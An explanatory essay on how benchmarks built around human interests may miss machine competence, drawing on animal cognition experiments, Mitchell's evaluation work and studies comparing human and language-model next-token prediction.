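# Human-centred tests of machine intelligence and the kinds of competence they may miss

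## How a test of intelligence depends on what its makers care about

A test of machine intelligence is a set of tasks that people give a computer system to judge what it can do. Most of these tests are now benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare systems with each other or with people. The tasks include school arithmetic, medical licensing questions, repairs to computer code and visual puzzles. Somebody chose each of them, usually because the result is useful or because people who can produce it seem clever to others.

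A system might therefore score badly on every existing test and still be highly competent at something no one thought to test. Such a system would have an alien competence, meaning reliable success at goals that people do not share or by means that people cannot follow. Whether any machine has one is an open question. Looking for it is also risky, because anyone who is free to invent goals for a machine can make any failure look like a success.

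Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer matches the key exactly. To see what a test might overlook, it helps to divide it instead into four choices its makers make: the set of goals, the conditions and interface under which the system pursues them, the scoring rule, and the comparison population.

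### Four choices in a driving test

The goals of an ordinary driving test are the ones that matter to other people on the road, such as pulling out at a junction without hitting anyone. Examiners do not ask learners to slide a car sideways round a gravel bend, a very hard manoeuvre that rally drivers do superbly, because it has no use in a town. The conditions suit a typical adult body, with pedals a leg's length from the seat and an examiner who gives directions aloud. A deaf candidate needs some other arrangement for the result to reflect much about their driving. The examiner scores by marking faults, which are things that someone in the passenger seat can see and has a reason to mind. The pass mark is based on an idea of a competent everyday motorist.

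A driving test is a good way to find out what the public wants to know before it lets someone drive on the road. It would be a strange test of general ability to control a vehicle, since a rally driver who had spent a lifetime on closed gravel stages and never driven on a roundabout might well fail it.

The same four choices show up in benchmarks. Bean and 29 expert reviewers quantified some of them in a review of 445 benchmarks for language models (programs trained on text to predict what comes next) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The makers had written new items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused an existing benchmark for 42.6%, and drawn on human exams or other pre-existing sources for 38.2%; the shares overlap because many benchmarks mix their sources. Only 7.0% relied purely on random sampling from a defined space of tasks, and even then someone first had to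 decide which tasks the space included.

Exams written for people can still reflect human limits when they are used to test machines. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a score on those problems would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers. The ban on calculators is a choice about test conditions, but it has also affected which goals the test includes.

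To score answers, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least some items, and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching only works if a person or a trusted program has already determined the answer, and human ratings depend on judges who can recognise a good answer when they see it. Both methods therefore miss successes that nobody knows how to recognise.

Of the articles, 32.4% included a human baseline, but such a baseline depends on which people are tested and under what conditions. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner complains that critics of machine performance have applied very little of their scepticism to human performance. He calls the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of what people can do "anthropofabulation".

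Tests of machine intelligence have mostly reflected the interests of a small group of people. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an analysis by Kraft, Simon and Schimmler of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which leaned towards questions about men and Western places. Most of the people who wrote the popular ones came from elite Western institutions. A wider group of writers could correct that lean, but they would all still be human, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes human minds as a small and fairly tight cluster in the space of all possible minds.

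*Measuring the Machine* (2026) makes the more radical claim that benchmarks construct capability through their task definitions rather than revealing it directly. This is a fair warning about headline scores. Taken literally, though, it would mean that tests cannot miss any competence, because a capability would exist only through the test that defined it. The worry about missed competence makes sense only if a system can have an ability that no test has yet brought out.

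### Competence, performance and two opposite biases

Linguists and psychologists use the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when something prompts it to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb, whereas someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Both are failures with language, and a score alone would not show which one came from a lack of knowledge.

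Babies seem to know that unsupported objects fall, even though they drop their favourite toys. When psychologists showed them puppet scenes, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone attributes the toy-dropping to poor motor control. The puppet scenes required babies only to look, so the result did not depend on how well they could hold things.

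Talk of "knowledge" may already assume too much about machines, so Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, redefine performance and competence without it. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair conditions, other than by luck. Conditions are fair when nothing irrelevant to the ability interferes with the mechanism behind it.

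People who judge competence from performance can make two opposite errors. Anthropomorphic bias means crediting a system with human capacities without sufficient evidence. Anthropocentric bias means judging a system by human standards without a reason to think those standards apply to it. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that fear of the first error has led researchers to make the second, by treating a language model's failures as proof that it lacks an ability but not treating its successes as proof that it has one.

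They divide anthropocentric bias into two kinds and support both with experiments on language models. Auxiliary oversight means missing a competence because some side demand of the test blocked it, as when a student who knows the material fails an exam because of nerves. Mechanistic chauvinism means denying a competence only because it works differently from the human one. A machine that adds correctly can add even if no person uses its method, as long as the method works for any numbers and not just memorised ones.

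### Where task selection comes in

In both of those biases, the tester has chosen a skill to measure, such as grammar or addition, but misjudges the conditions or the means. Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence refers to "some normative standard of success on a task", so somebody has to choose the task. Task-selection bias arises when tasks are included in a test because people care about their outcomes. A driving examiner could remove every side demand and accept every odd way of holding the wheel, but the rally driver would still get no credit for skill on gravel, because the test doesn't cover it.

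The boundary is less clear when motivation is involved. In the mirror test, experimenters put a visible mark on an animal's body and watch whether it uses its reflection to investigate. An animal may fail simply because it does not mind having a mark. Millière and Rathkopf class this as an auxiliary factor, which is reasonable because the experimenters were testing for self-recognition and the animal may have it. Psychologists address this kind of indifference by changing the reward. Firestone lists water, alcohol or cocaine for rodents, stickers or plush toys for children, and money or course credit for adults. Changing the reward works when the experimenter already has a capacity in mind and needs to motivate the subject to show it, but it does not help with a capacity nobody has thought of.

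Selection can mislead even inside a single agreed goal. Ullman and colleagues cut photographs down to small patches and found that people recognise the object almost perfectly until the patch shrinks below a critical size, at which point their accuracy collapses. Image-recognition networks declined gradually on the same patches, and the researchers concluded that people and networks recognise things in fundamentally different ways. But the patches came from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues let the networks pick out patches of their own, the networks showed the same sudden collapse. Everyone in this dispute cared about recognising objects, and the choice of patches was enough to produce an apparent difference in kind. (Some difference does remain, as Firestone grants, since people and networks needed different patches in the first place.)

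### The argument in steps

The case against reading too much into a low score can be set out as follows.

1. Competence shows only in the pursuit of some goal.
2. A test samples a limited number of goals from all those that a system might pursue.
3. Human interest does the sampling.
4. A system may be able at goals outside the sample, and poor at or indifferent to the goals inside it.
5. So a low score is weak evidence of low competence.

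"Low competence" in the last line has to mean low competence overall, because a low score in arithmetic under fair conditions is good evidence of being bad at arithmetic.

The horse Clever Hans is a famous illustration of premise 4. He amazed Germany in the early twentieth century by tapping out answers to sums with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst established that Hans could not answer when the questioner did not know the answer, or when he could not see the questioner's face. Hans could not do arithmetic. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, calls him a genius at reading the tiny involuntary changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping, a skill more useful to a horse. A proper arithmetic test would have given Hans zero without detecting this skill. The example is limited, though, in that Pfungst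 was able to name the hidden skill because people read faces too.

How strongly a low score counts as evidence of incompetence depends on how often a competent system's abilities fall outside the test's sample. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system has a 50% chance of being highly competent at something before the test, and that an incompetent system scores low 95% of the time. If a competent system scores low only 5% of the time, because ability tends to carry over, a low score raises the probability of incompetence from 50% to 95%. If a competent system scores low 60% of the time, the same score raises it only to about 61% (0.95 divided by 0.95 + 0.60). The word "may" in premise 4 is enough to stop a low score from being proof, but it doesn't establish which of these cases applies.

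Each of these premises is open to a different objection. Premise 1 puts no limit on what counts as a goal, so a critic could say that every behaviour serves some goal, even a stone's lying still. Premise 2 would fail for a measure that scored a system across every environment a computer could simulate, rather than a small sample. Against premise 3, Millière and Rathkopf raise an objection to their own position. Humans are the only undisputed case of thinking driven by language, and language models learned from human writing, so the human case seems to be the proper standard and not just the one that interests us. They still think that human abilities are a sensible template for starting the search but should not be treated as entry requirements.

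One objection to premise 4 is that ability spreads, so a system that is good at planning in one area will be good at it in most others. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis makes this objection more precise. It holds that agents with very different final goals would still seek many of the same useful things, including better technology and more resources. A machine with a bizarre goal might then have to become good at engineering to achieve it. The inference to line 5 faces a different objection, about the word "competence". A hospital that tests a system on medicine wants to know how well it does at medicine, and would consider its unknown talents elsewhere irrelevant.

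### Why a weak form of the orthogonality thesis is enough

Premise 4 also assumes that being capable does not by itself make a system care about what people care about. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general version of this assumption. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimal places of pi forever. He allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

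Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim that an intelligent agent could pursue any kind of goal. It starts from a thought experiment in which aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could go through the same reasoning unpaid. In the weak form, some possible agent pursues the goal effectively. In the strong form, that agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and the only difficulty it faces is that of the goal itself.

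The weak form is enough for premise 4, which requires only that a highly capable system with goals outside the human sample could exist. The premise allows for such a system being awkward to build, needing a peculiar design, or being unable to have certain goals. Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, defends a restricted thesis that excludes goals of unfeasible complexity and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, which still leaves many goals that no examiner would think of.

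Neither form implies anything about how common such systems are, so neither settles the choice between 5% and 60% above. According to Arbital, the thesis concerns the space of possible designs and implies nothing about what a researcher would want to build. Developers mostly train machines towards results that people asked for, which should make wholly foreign goals rarer among actual machines than among possible ones. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a recent attack on the strong form, argues that among agents that have to survive and compete, selection favours goals that call for more intelligence and keep options open. If that is right, capable sand-counters would be rare, but the post disclaims any guarantee that the winners would share human goals.

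### Three situations

How much of a human test still works depends on where the question came from and whether people can follow the answer.

Competence is easiest to judge when a person asks a question and can understand the answer. For example, someone can ask a system for the product of two large numbers and check the result by hand. The goal is shared and success is easy to recognise, so a tester who underrates the system here has probably misjudged either the conditions of the test (auxiliary oversight) or the means by which the system reached its answer (mechanistic chauvinism).

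A system may answer a question people care about in a way they cannot follow. Firestone mentions programs that beat the best human players at complex video games with strategies that experts found close to nonsensical. This is a mild case, because the score shows who won. Mathematics has no score, but a formal proof is written so that a program can check every step against stated rules. People may learn from such a proof that a statement is true while having no idea why.

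A system may also pursue questions that no human has asked. People would easily understand some of these, such as how many grains are in a pile of sand, and a patient person could check a small part of the count. Others might rest on concepts that mean nothing to any human. In both cases no examiner has set the goal, so there is no agreed scoring rule and no obvious population to compare the system with. An observer has to work out from the behaviour alone what the system is succeeding at, if anything.

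## Animals that failed tests built for human bodies and senses

Psychologists test animals that can't follow instructions or explain what went wrong. More than once they have concluded that a species lacks an ability, then found signs of it after changing the test. The best-known cases concern gibbons pulling strings, elephants reaching for food, and elephants and dogs recognising themselves. These cases are all more complicated than this summary suggests, and the details affect how much can be learned from them about machines.

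### Gibbons and the raised string

Gibbons are small apes that live high in the forests of Asia and travel by swinging from their arms. Early researchers thought they were less intelligent than chimpanzees. In 1929 Robert and Ada Yerkes reviewed an experiment in which a gibbon did not open a bolted food box until the third day, and they took this as a sign that gibbons were clearly inferior to the great apes.

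In 1967 Benjamin Beck gave four gibbons a series of problems with strings and bananas. A gibbon's long hand suits swinging but makes it hard to pick up a string lying flat on a table, so Beck raised the ends of the strings. In the easiest problem, the gibbon only had to pull in a string with a banana on it. In the hardest, Beck tied one end of the string to the cage, fixed the banana partway along and ran the rest around a peg, so the free end was also within reach. Pulling the free end did nothing. The gibbon had to pull the tied end, which first moved the banana away from it until the string came clear of the peg.

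All four gibbons solved the hardest problem, taking 94 seconds on average, compared with about 9 seconds for the easiest. Beck thought they might have had some insight into it, because in 8 of the 12 solved trials the gibbon did something else for a while, then came back and made the right move straight away. But trial and error could explain much of this, because in 11 of the 12 trials the gibbon had already pulled the wrong end, often repeatedly, and solving the problem once didn't lead to an instant solution the next time.

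Beck compared his gibbons favourably with the chimpanzees in Wolfgang Köhler's experiments of the early twentieth century. Gibbons had a worse reputation before this, but monkeys are good at string problems too, and wild gibbons pull in branches and vines to reach fruit. Beck also raised the strings in every problem, so his results don't show how the same four gibbons would have done with strings flat on the table.

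### The elephant that stood on a cube

Köhler's chimpanzees used sticks and boxes to get bananas that hung out of reach. Elephants did badly on problems of this kind, which was surprising given their large brains and varied tool use. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) gave three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington another problem of this kind. They put fruit outside the bars of the indoor enclosure and supplied bamboo sticks. None of the elephants used a stick to reach for the fruit, although they used the sticks to scratch themselves and pry at the doors.

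The researchers wondered whether the bars were getting in the way, or whether the task made little sense for an elephant. They moved the test outdoors, hung fruit from a cable just too high to reach, and provided sticks and something to stand on. The two adult females got an aluminium tub, and Kandula, a seven-year-old male, got a plastic cube he already knew as a toy.

In 28 sessions the females reached for the fruit but never moved the tub. Kandula did no better in his first six sessions. In the seventh he rolled the cube under the fruit, put his front feet on it and pulled the branch down. The next day he used the cube nine times. When the researchers later hid it in a passageway, he went looking for it. When they swapped it for a tractor tyre, he used the tyre in three sessions out of four. Given only low blocks and a large ball, he mostly stood on the ball. He also stacked two blocks,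 but his trunk was still several inches short of the food.

Foerder and colleagues blame the earlier failures on the sticks. An elephant finds food by smelling and feeling with the tip of its trunk. When it holds a stick, the tip curls back and may close, which interferes with the senses it needs to find the food. Kandula's behaviour fits this explanation quite well, since he wanted the fruit and had sticks nearby, but only ever got it by bringing his trunk closer.

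The two females' failures are harder to explain, because they also had something to stand on. One of them, Kandula's mother Shanthi, had several times moved objects and stood on them to reach things when she was an adolescent, but she did not do so in the redesigned test. Anyone who had stopped testing after Kandula's sixth session would have recorded a failure for all three elephants.

### A bigger mirror and a mirror made of smells

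Researchers had also tried the mirror test on two Asian elephants, with a fairly small mirror beyond the reach of their trunks, and both failed. For *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006) built a mirror almost two and a half metres square, strong enough for an elephant to lean on, and gave three adult females at the Bronx Zoo access to it. Two of them tried to climb up and look behind it. All three brought food to eat in front of it and moved their heads in and out of view, and one used her trunk to pull her own ear towards the mirror.

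The researchers then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross of similar paint on the other. An elephant called Happy went to the mirror and afterwards touched her head 12 times on or near the white cross, but never near the invisible one. The other two elephants touched neither cross. Happy didn't repeat the result on two further days of marking, and when the researchers marked all three again two months later, none responded.

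Only one of the three elephants, Happy, passed, and only once. Plotnik and colleagues point out that in some studies fewer than half of chimpanzees pass, and that apes which do pass soon lose interest in the mark. They add that elephants throw mud and dust over themselves, so a small spot of paint "may be trivial to them". This is plausible, and the mud-throwing is easy to observe. But if touching the mark counts as recognition and not touching it counts as boredom, the later sessions can't count against the claim of self-recognition, which then depends entirely on Happy's first day. The researchers also had to skip a useful control, in which the elephant wears the visible mark while the mirror is covered, because each elephant had a companion that might have noticed the mark first.

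Mirror tests may not suit species that rely mainly on a sense other than sight, or that interpret looking differently. National Geographic's *Elephants recognise themselves in mirror* says that gorillas may do poorly because they treat direct facial contact as aggression, and that dogs depend mainly on smell. To test dogs by smell, Horowitz used an "olfactory mirror" in *Smelling themselves* (2017). Each dog could sniff one canister of its own urine and another of its own urine with an added smell, which served as the mark.

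Horowitz's first experiment involved 36 dogs, one of which never sniffed both canisters in any trial. The dogs spent longer sniffing the altered urine than the plain urine. But the added smell came from a sliver of diseased spleen, and the dogs sniffed the spleen on its own for about as long as the mixture, so they may simply have been interested in the spleen. Horowitz repeated the experiment with 12 new dogs, using a little aniseed oil instead of spleen. These dogs spent longer on the mixture than on either their own urine or the aniseed alone, though only 10 or 11 dogs contributed to each comparison.

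This is decent evidence that dogs notice a change in their own smell, but it doesn't show whether they know the smell is theirs. In the first experiment, dogs that lived with another dog sniffed their own urine and their housemate's for about equally long, so their own may just be a familiar smell. To help answer that, Horowitz suggests altering the housemate's urine too and comparing the results.

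Gordon Gallup, who invented the mirror test, and James Anderson made a sharper objection in 2018. They argued that a dog that recognised its own altered smell should have gone on to smell its own body, just as a chimpanzee touches its own forehead, but Horowitz reported no such behaviour. Cazzolla Gatti quotes the objection in *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back* and answers that he had already reported such behaviour in a smell test of his own in 2016, so he has a stake in the dispute. Horowitz defends her test by saying that the mirror test never required an animal to remove the mark, only to investigate it. That is true, but a chimpanzee investigates a mark on its own body, while her dogs investigated a tin. Giving elephants a bigger mirror did not change what counted as a pass, but Horowitz changed the scoring rule as well as the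 sense, so critics can reasonably ask whether it is still the same test.

### Clever Hans and the opposite mistake

Redesigning a test can also reveal that an animal never had the ability it seemed to have. Besides doing sums, Clever Hans appeared to tell the time, recognise playing cards and name the composers of pieces of music, and in 1904 admirers hailed him as the first thinking animal. Sceptics assumed his trainer was giving him signals, but Hans did just as well when the trainer was away, and an official study that year declared his abilities genuine.

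Sending Hans's trainer away was a good check for fraud, but the horse still faced a questioner who knew the answer. Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what Hans could see, and these turned out to be the conditions that mattered. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* adds that Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress the signals.

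Cases like this influenced the design of Horowitz's dog experiments. The experimenter didn't know which canister held what, and she turned her back before the dog was released. The owners didn't know either, and they had to count how often their dog looked round at them, partly to keep their own eyes off the canisters. Without such precautions, a test that suits the animal better may also make it easier for the animal to copy the answer from a person.

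### Two names for underrating animals

Pfungst's result made anthropomorphism the bias that researchers were expected to guard against. Frans de Waal, the primatologist who worked on the elephant mirror study, thought that many of his colleagues had overcorrected. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to accept that humans and other animals share a trait. His main argument, based on evolution, was that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes produce the behaviour.

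Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" describes comparing animals with an inflated picture of what people can do. The word joins anthropocentrism to confabulation, the habit of making up a flattering story about why we did something. People who drag a chair over to reach a high shelf, for example, have usually stood on a chair before, and we don't deny that they had insight for that reason. A critic who denied that Kandula had any insight because his keepers had already trained him to stand on a tub would be holding him to a stricter standard.

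Of these ideas, only Buckner's complaint transfers easily to machines, because it doesn't depend on kinship. The remedy is to give people the same test under the same conditions and count their mistakes too. De Waal's argument depends on common descent, so it is strong for chimpanzees, weaker for elephants and doesn't apply to computer programs.

### Mitchell's proposal for testing AI systems

In an invited talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, Melanie Mitchell recommended that AI researchers borrow methods from the study of animals and babies. The psychologist Michael Frank had already joked that his field had spent years studying an alien intelligence, human children. In her written account, Mitchell advises researchers to distrust their first impressions, test rival explanations, vary the questions, examine how a system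 gets its answers, separate competence from performance, and study errors.

One of Mitchell's examples is a 2007 study in which babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill. A second puppet helped it up in one scene, and a third pushed it down in another. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper, which suggested that they preferred kind behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they changed which scenes included the bouncing, babies tended to choose whichever puppet appeared with it. The original study's lead researcher replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a much larger replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell takes no side on what babies understand, but she admires the dispute because each group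 looked for a more mundane explanation and tested it.

Her own work applies the same approach to language models. An earlier study had found that OpenAI's GPT-3 did about as well as people or better on several analogy tests, including puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis wrote new versions with a shuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did substantially worse. This is good evidence that the skill was less general than the original scores suggested, though part of the drop might come from the separate difficulty of keeping track of an unfamiliar alphabet.

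Another of her experiments found errors in both directions. Her group gave people and three leading models of 2025 puzzles from a set called ConceptARC. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each rule is built around a simple idea, such as inside and outside. The researchers asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The rest of the models' rules were wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended idea.

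Part of the trouble came from the interface. People saw colours, but the models got a grid of digits, with 8 standing for light blue, for example. In a puzzle that people understood as about horizontal and vertical shapes, Google's Gemini produced a rule about the numerical properties of the digits, which no human solver could have used. The rule fitted the examples, but Gemini's grid was wrong. OpenAI's o3 produced a rule that didn't fit the examples and still got the right grid, by chance. Scoring only the grids would have given o3 the same credit as a person who understood the puzzle.

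The models did much worse on picture versions of the puzzles. Yet they sometimes produced the intended rule but failed to apply it, for instance because they got the grid's dimensions wrong. Mitchell counts this as competence hidden by poor performance, and it is the closest parallel in her talk to the elephant with a stick in its trunk.

A rule about digits that fits every example is arguably a perfectly good rule, which only a human would call wrong. Mitchell prefers the human rule because she wants to predict how a system will apply its abilities in a world that people have arranged, where a rule tied to arbitrary colour codes is unlikely to be much use. That is a good reason to use human standards in this test, but it would be less convincing if the question were what else the system might be good at.

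### What the animals wanted

The experimenters usually had a good idea of what the animal wanted, or at least of what they were looking for. Beck's gibbons had gone without food for 20 to 23 hours, so they very likely wanted the banana. Foerder and colleagues didn't keep their elephants hungry, but they used fruit, which elephants like. Horowitz knew that dogs sniff urine without encouragement. The researchers then changed the string, the tool, the mirror or the sense the test relied on. Their successes are evidence that poor test conditions can hide a competence, which Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight. None of the studies found an animal that was brilliant at something nobody had thought to look for.

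A few details bear more directly on the question of goals. When Beck laid out a string with no banana attached, all four gibbons pulled it anyway. He thought the string itself interested them, but they may not have understood that it had to be attached to the food. Happy's indifference to later marks raises a similar doubt that changing the mirror could not settle. Kandula gives the clearest example. In his eighth session he rolled the cube to a tree to look inside a toy fixed there, and later to the edge of the yard, where he stood on it to reach some blossom. No one had set him either task. The researchers could tell what he was trying to do because an elephant reaching for blossom looks much like one reaching for fruit.

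These stories are also a poor basis for estimating how often a failed test is misleading, because they are famous for redesigns that worked, or seemed to. Horowitz notes that macaques and other monkeys have not passed the mirror test, and other researchers have tried hard to help them pass. Some failures probably do mean that the animal lacks the ability.

The cases still give some indirect support to the worry about goals, because they show how convincingly a flawed test can suggest a lack of ability. Before Kandula, some researchers had attributed the elephants' poor results to their brains, suggesting that large and widely spaced neurons made them process information slowly. That weakness may not have existed, and the researchers had overlooked a more ordinary obstacle, the tool the elephants had to hold in their trunks. If experts can miss something that visible, they could also miss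 an aim they don't share. A broader range of tasks would not remove the problem by itself, because even a test meant for every species and machine, such as Legg and Hutter's measure over all computable environments, has to reach its subject through some interface.

Researchers improved the animal tests by learning how gibbons grip, how elephants feed and what dogs sniff when left alone. They can't observe a language model in the wild, but they can consider how it was trained. Mitchell cites a study in which GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, was more likely to get a task wrong when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent to one it could do. This pattern is hard to explain in terms of reasoning alone, but one might expect it from a system trained to predict text.

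## Language models and the task of predicting the next word

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the long first stage of training, by repeating one exercise over an enormous amount of text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is usually a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The training program checks which token came next and adjusts the model so that it would have given that token a slightly higher probability.

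Few benchmarks test next-word prediction, and people rarely do it for its own sake. This makes it a good task for finding a competence that human-centred tests leave out, especially since the correct answer is simply the word that comes next in the text.

### What the training rewards

The loss function is the formula that turns the model's probabilities into a penalty. For each token, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared. In base 2, a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two bits and 1/1,024 costs ten. The loss L over a text of N tokens is the average penalty:

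L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Researchers often instead report perplexity, which is 2 to the power L. A perplexity of 16 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

In the sentence "It rained all day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya", a quiz writer would blank out "Kenya", because filling it in takes some knowledge. The loss function, however, weights every word equally. A model that raises its probability for "Kenya" from 1/4 to 1/2 lowers its loss by one bit, and the same change for "capital" after "the", or for "rained" after "It", lowers the loss by exactly as much.

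Although every token has equal weight, some words affect the final result more than others. A model that already gives "of" a 99% probability after "capital" has almost nothing left to gain there. Common words appear so often that a small improvement in predicting them can improve the result more than learning a rare fact perfectly. Benchmarks tend to put more emphasis on rare facts than on common patterns, such as where commas go in news reports.

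### A 2023 argument about GPT-4

In 2023, about a month after GPT-4's release, an argument appeared online that human benchmarks badly understate the abilities of such models. According to this argument, GPT-2 was already better than people at predicting text in general. People could beat it only on a small set of tokens, selected for what people care about most, and benchmarks are drawn from that set. Yet GPT-4 rivalled people even on those tokens, although its loss function gave them no special weight. The analogy was a science fiction writer who wants only to write better stories and ends up matching the top scientists in every field as a side effect. Such a writer would presumably have a great deal of ability that science exams don't measure. The conclusion was that GPT-4 was arguably already far beyond human intelligence.

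One reader objected that such a brilliant system should by then have produced some recognisable work of genius. The author in effect conceded that he or she could not point to one, but answered that genius in areas people don't understand or care about would not look like genius. That is true, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because the lack of visible genius then can't count as evidence for or against hidden genius. The author also admitted having no principled way to measure how general an ability is.

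The comparison to the writer also has a problem. Even if the loss function treats all tokens alike, people chose what to write, and they have written a huge amount about medicine, law, programming and how to pass exams. GPT-4's training text was therefore full of the things people care about before anyone built a benchmark. The argument also applies only to pretraining, as its author acknowledged. Later training aims much more directly at what people want, so a good mathematics score from a reasoning model is hardly a side effect. These models write out intermediate steps before answering, and Millière and Rathkopf describe how developers train them on selected examples of reasoning and on problems with checkable answers.

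### People against models

The premise about GPT-2 is easier to check. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested it in two experiments, reported in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. Their participants were staff and advisers of their laboratory, Redwood Research, and members of a Facebook group.

In the first experiment, 60 people guessed the next token in passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. After each guess, they saw the right token and guessed the one after it. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same material, and GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

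Part of the gap came from the format. Players had to guess GPT-2's tokens, some of which are fragments of words. When the researchers kept only the tokens that were whole words, about 62% of them, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because fragments confuse people or because the filter also removed many rare names, on which models have an advantage. They largely ruled out that the models had memorised the test passages, since the models they checked scored almost the same on training text as on text kept out of training.

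The loss function scores a language model's estimate of how likely each option is, rather than a single best guess. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) draws this distinction in discussing a 1951 game in which Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text. Shannon's players had to find the most likely letter, which is a different skill from estimating the probability of every option, and someone could be good at one and poor at the other.

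The second experiment therefore tried to measure human perplexity. Nobody can write down a probability for each of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so Shlegeris and colleagues asked 54 people for comparisons. Each player saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one from the original text and one generated by the smallest version of GPT-2, and chose one of 11 options, from 99% to 1%, for how likely the first token was to be the real one. Each answer gives the ratio between the player's probabilities for the two tokens, and the probability of the right token can be calculated from enough of these ratios. If a language had only three words, and a player thought each wrong word half as likely as the right one, the player's probability for the right word would be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. For the full vocabulary, the researchers sampled a few likely alternatives to each token and used them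 to estimate the rest of the sum.

People did worse than GPT-2 on this measure too, but the scoring method heavily penalises anyone who says 99% when they should have said 80%, even if they usually pick the right token. Some players also found the scoring confusing. The method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and it used only 120 test tokens. Using so few rivals also introduces a known error in the opposite direction, making any predictor look better than it is, by up to half a bit in the researchers' checks. The first experiment is more convincing, and an earlier study cited by Shlegeris and colleagues supports it. In that study, 50 people's combined guesses were right for 28% of a podcast transcript, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

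Most newer comparisons address a different question. *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024) is one of the few that compares people directly with a model. In it, 13 people tried to predict the next clause of a story. ChatGPT correctly predicted eight clauses that none of the six or seven people who tried each one predicted, though it may have memorised the stories.

Other researchers compare a model's probabilities with the range of answers people give when they fill in a missing word. Ilia (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, found that GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT all matched the spread of human answers poorly, and *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) found that models greatly underestimate the probability of the words people choose. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) still treats the mismatch as an open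 problem, and compares models of different sizes to see what brings them closer to people.

These results don't contradict Shlegeris and colleagues. Predicting what a writer wrote is a different task from predicting what readers would guess, and being very good at the first may make a model worse at the second. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that as models get better at predicting words, their probabilities match human reading data better at first, but then worse. It proposes making the models less superhuman. Models may draw on far more memory than any reader has, so a test that used human guesses as its answer key could penalise a model for predicting the right word.

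### From better prediction to greater intelligence

The case for treating prediction as a sign of intelligence is that a good predictor has to model the causes of text. *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model given only 8633 has to factorise it to predict the rest, which is much harder when the numbers are large. Similarly, a scientist can write a results section by reporting what happened in the laboratory, but a predictor would have to work out the results in advance. The post concludes that the task does not limit a predictor to the intelligence of the people who wrote the text.

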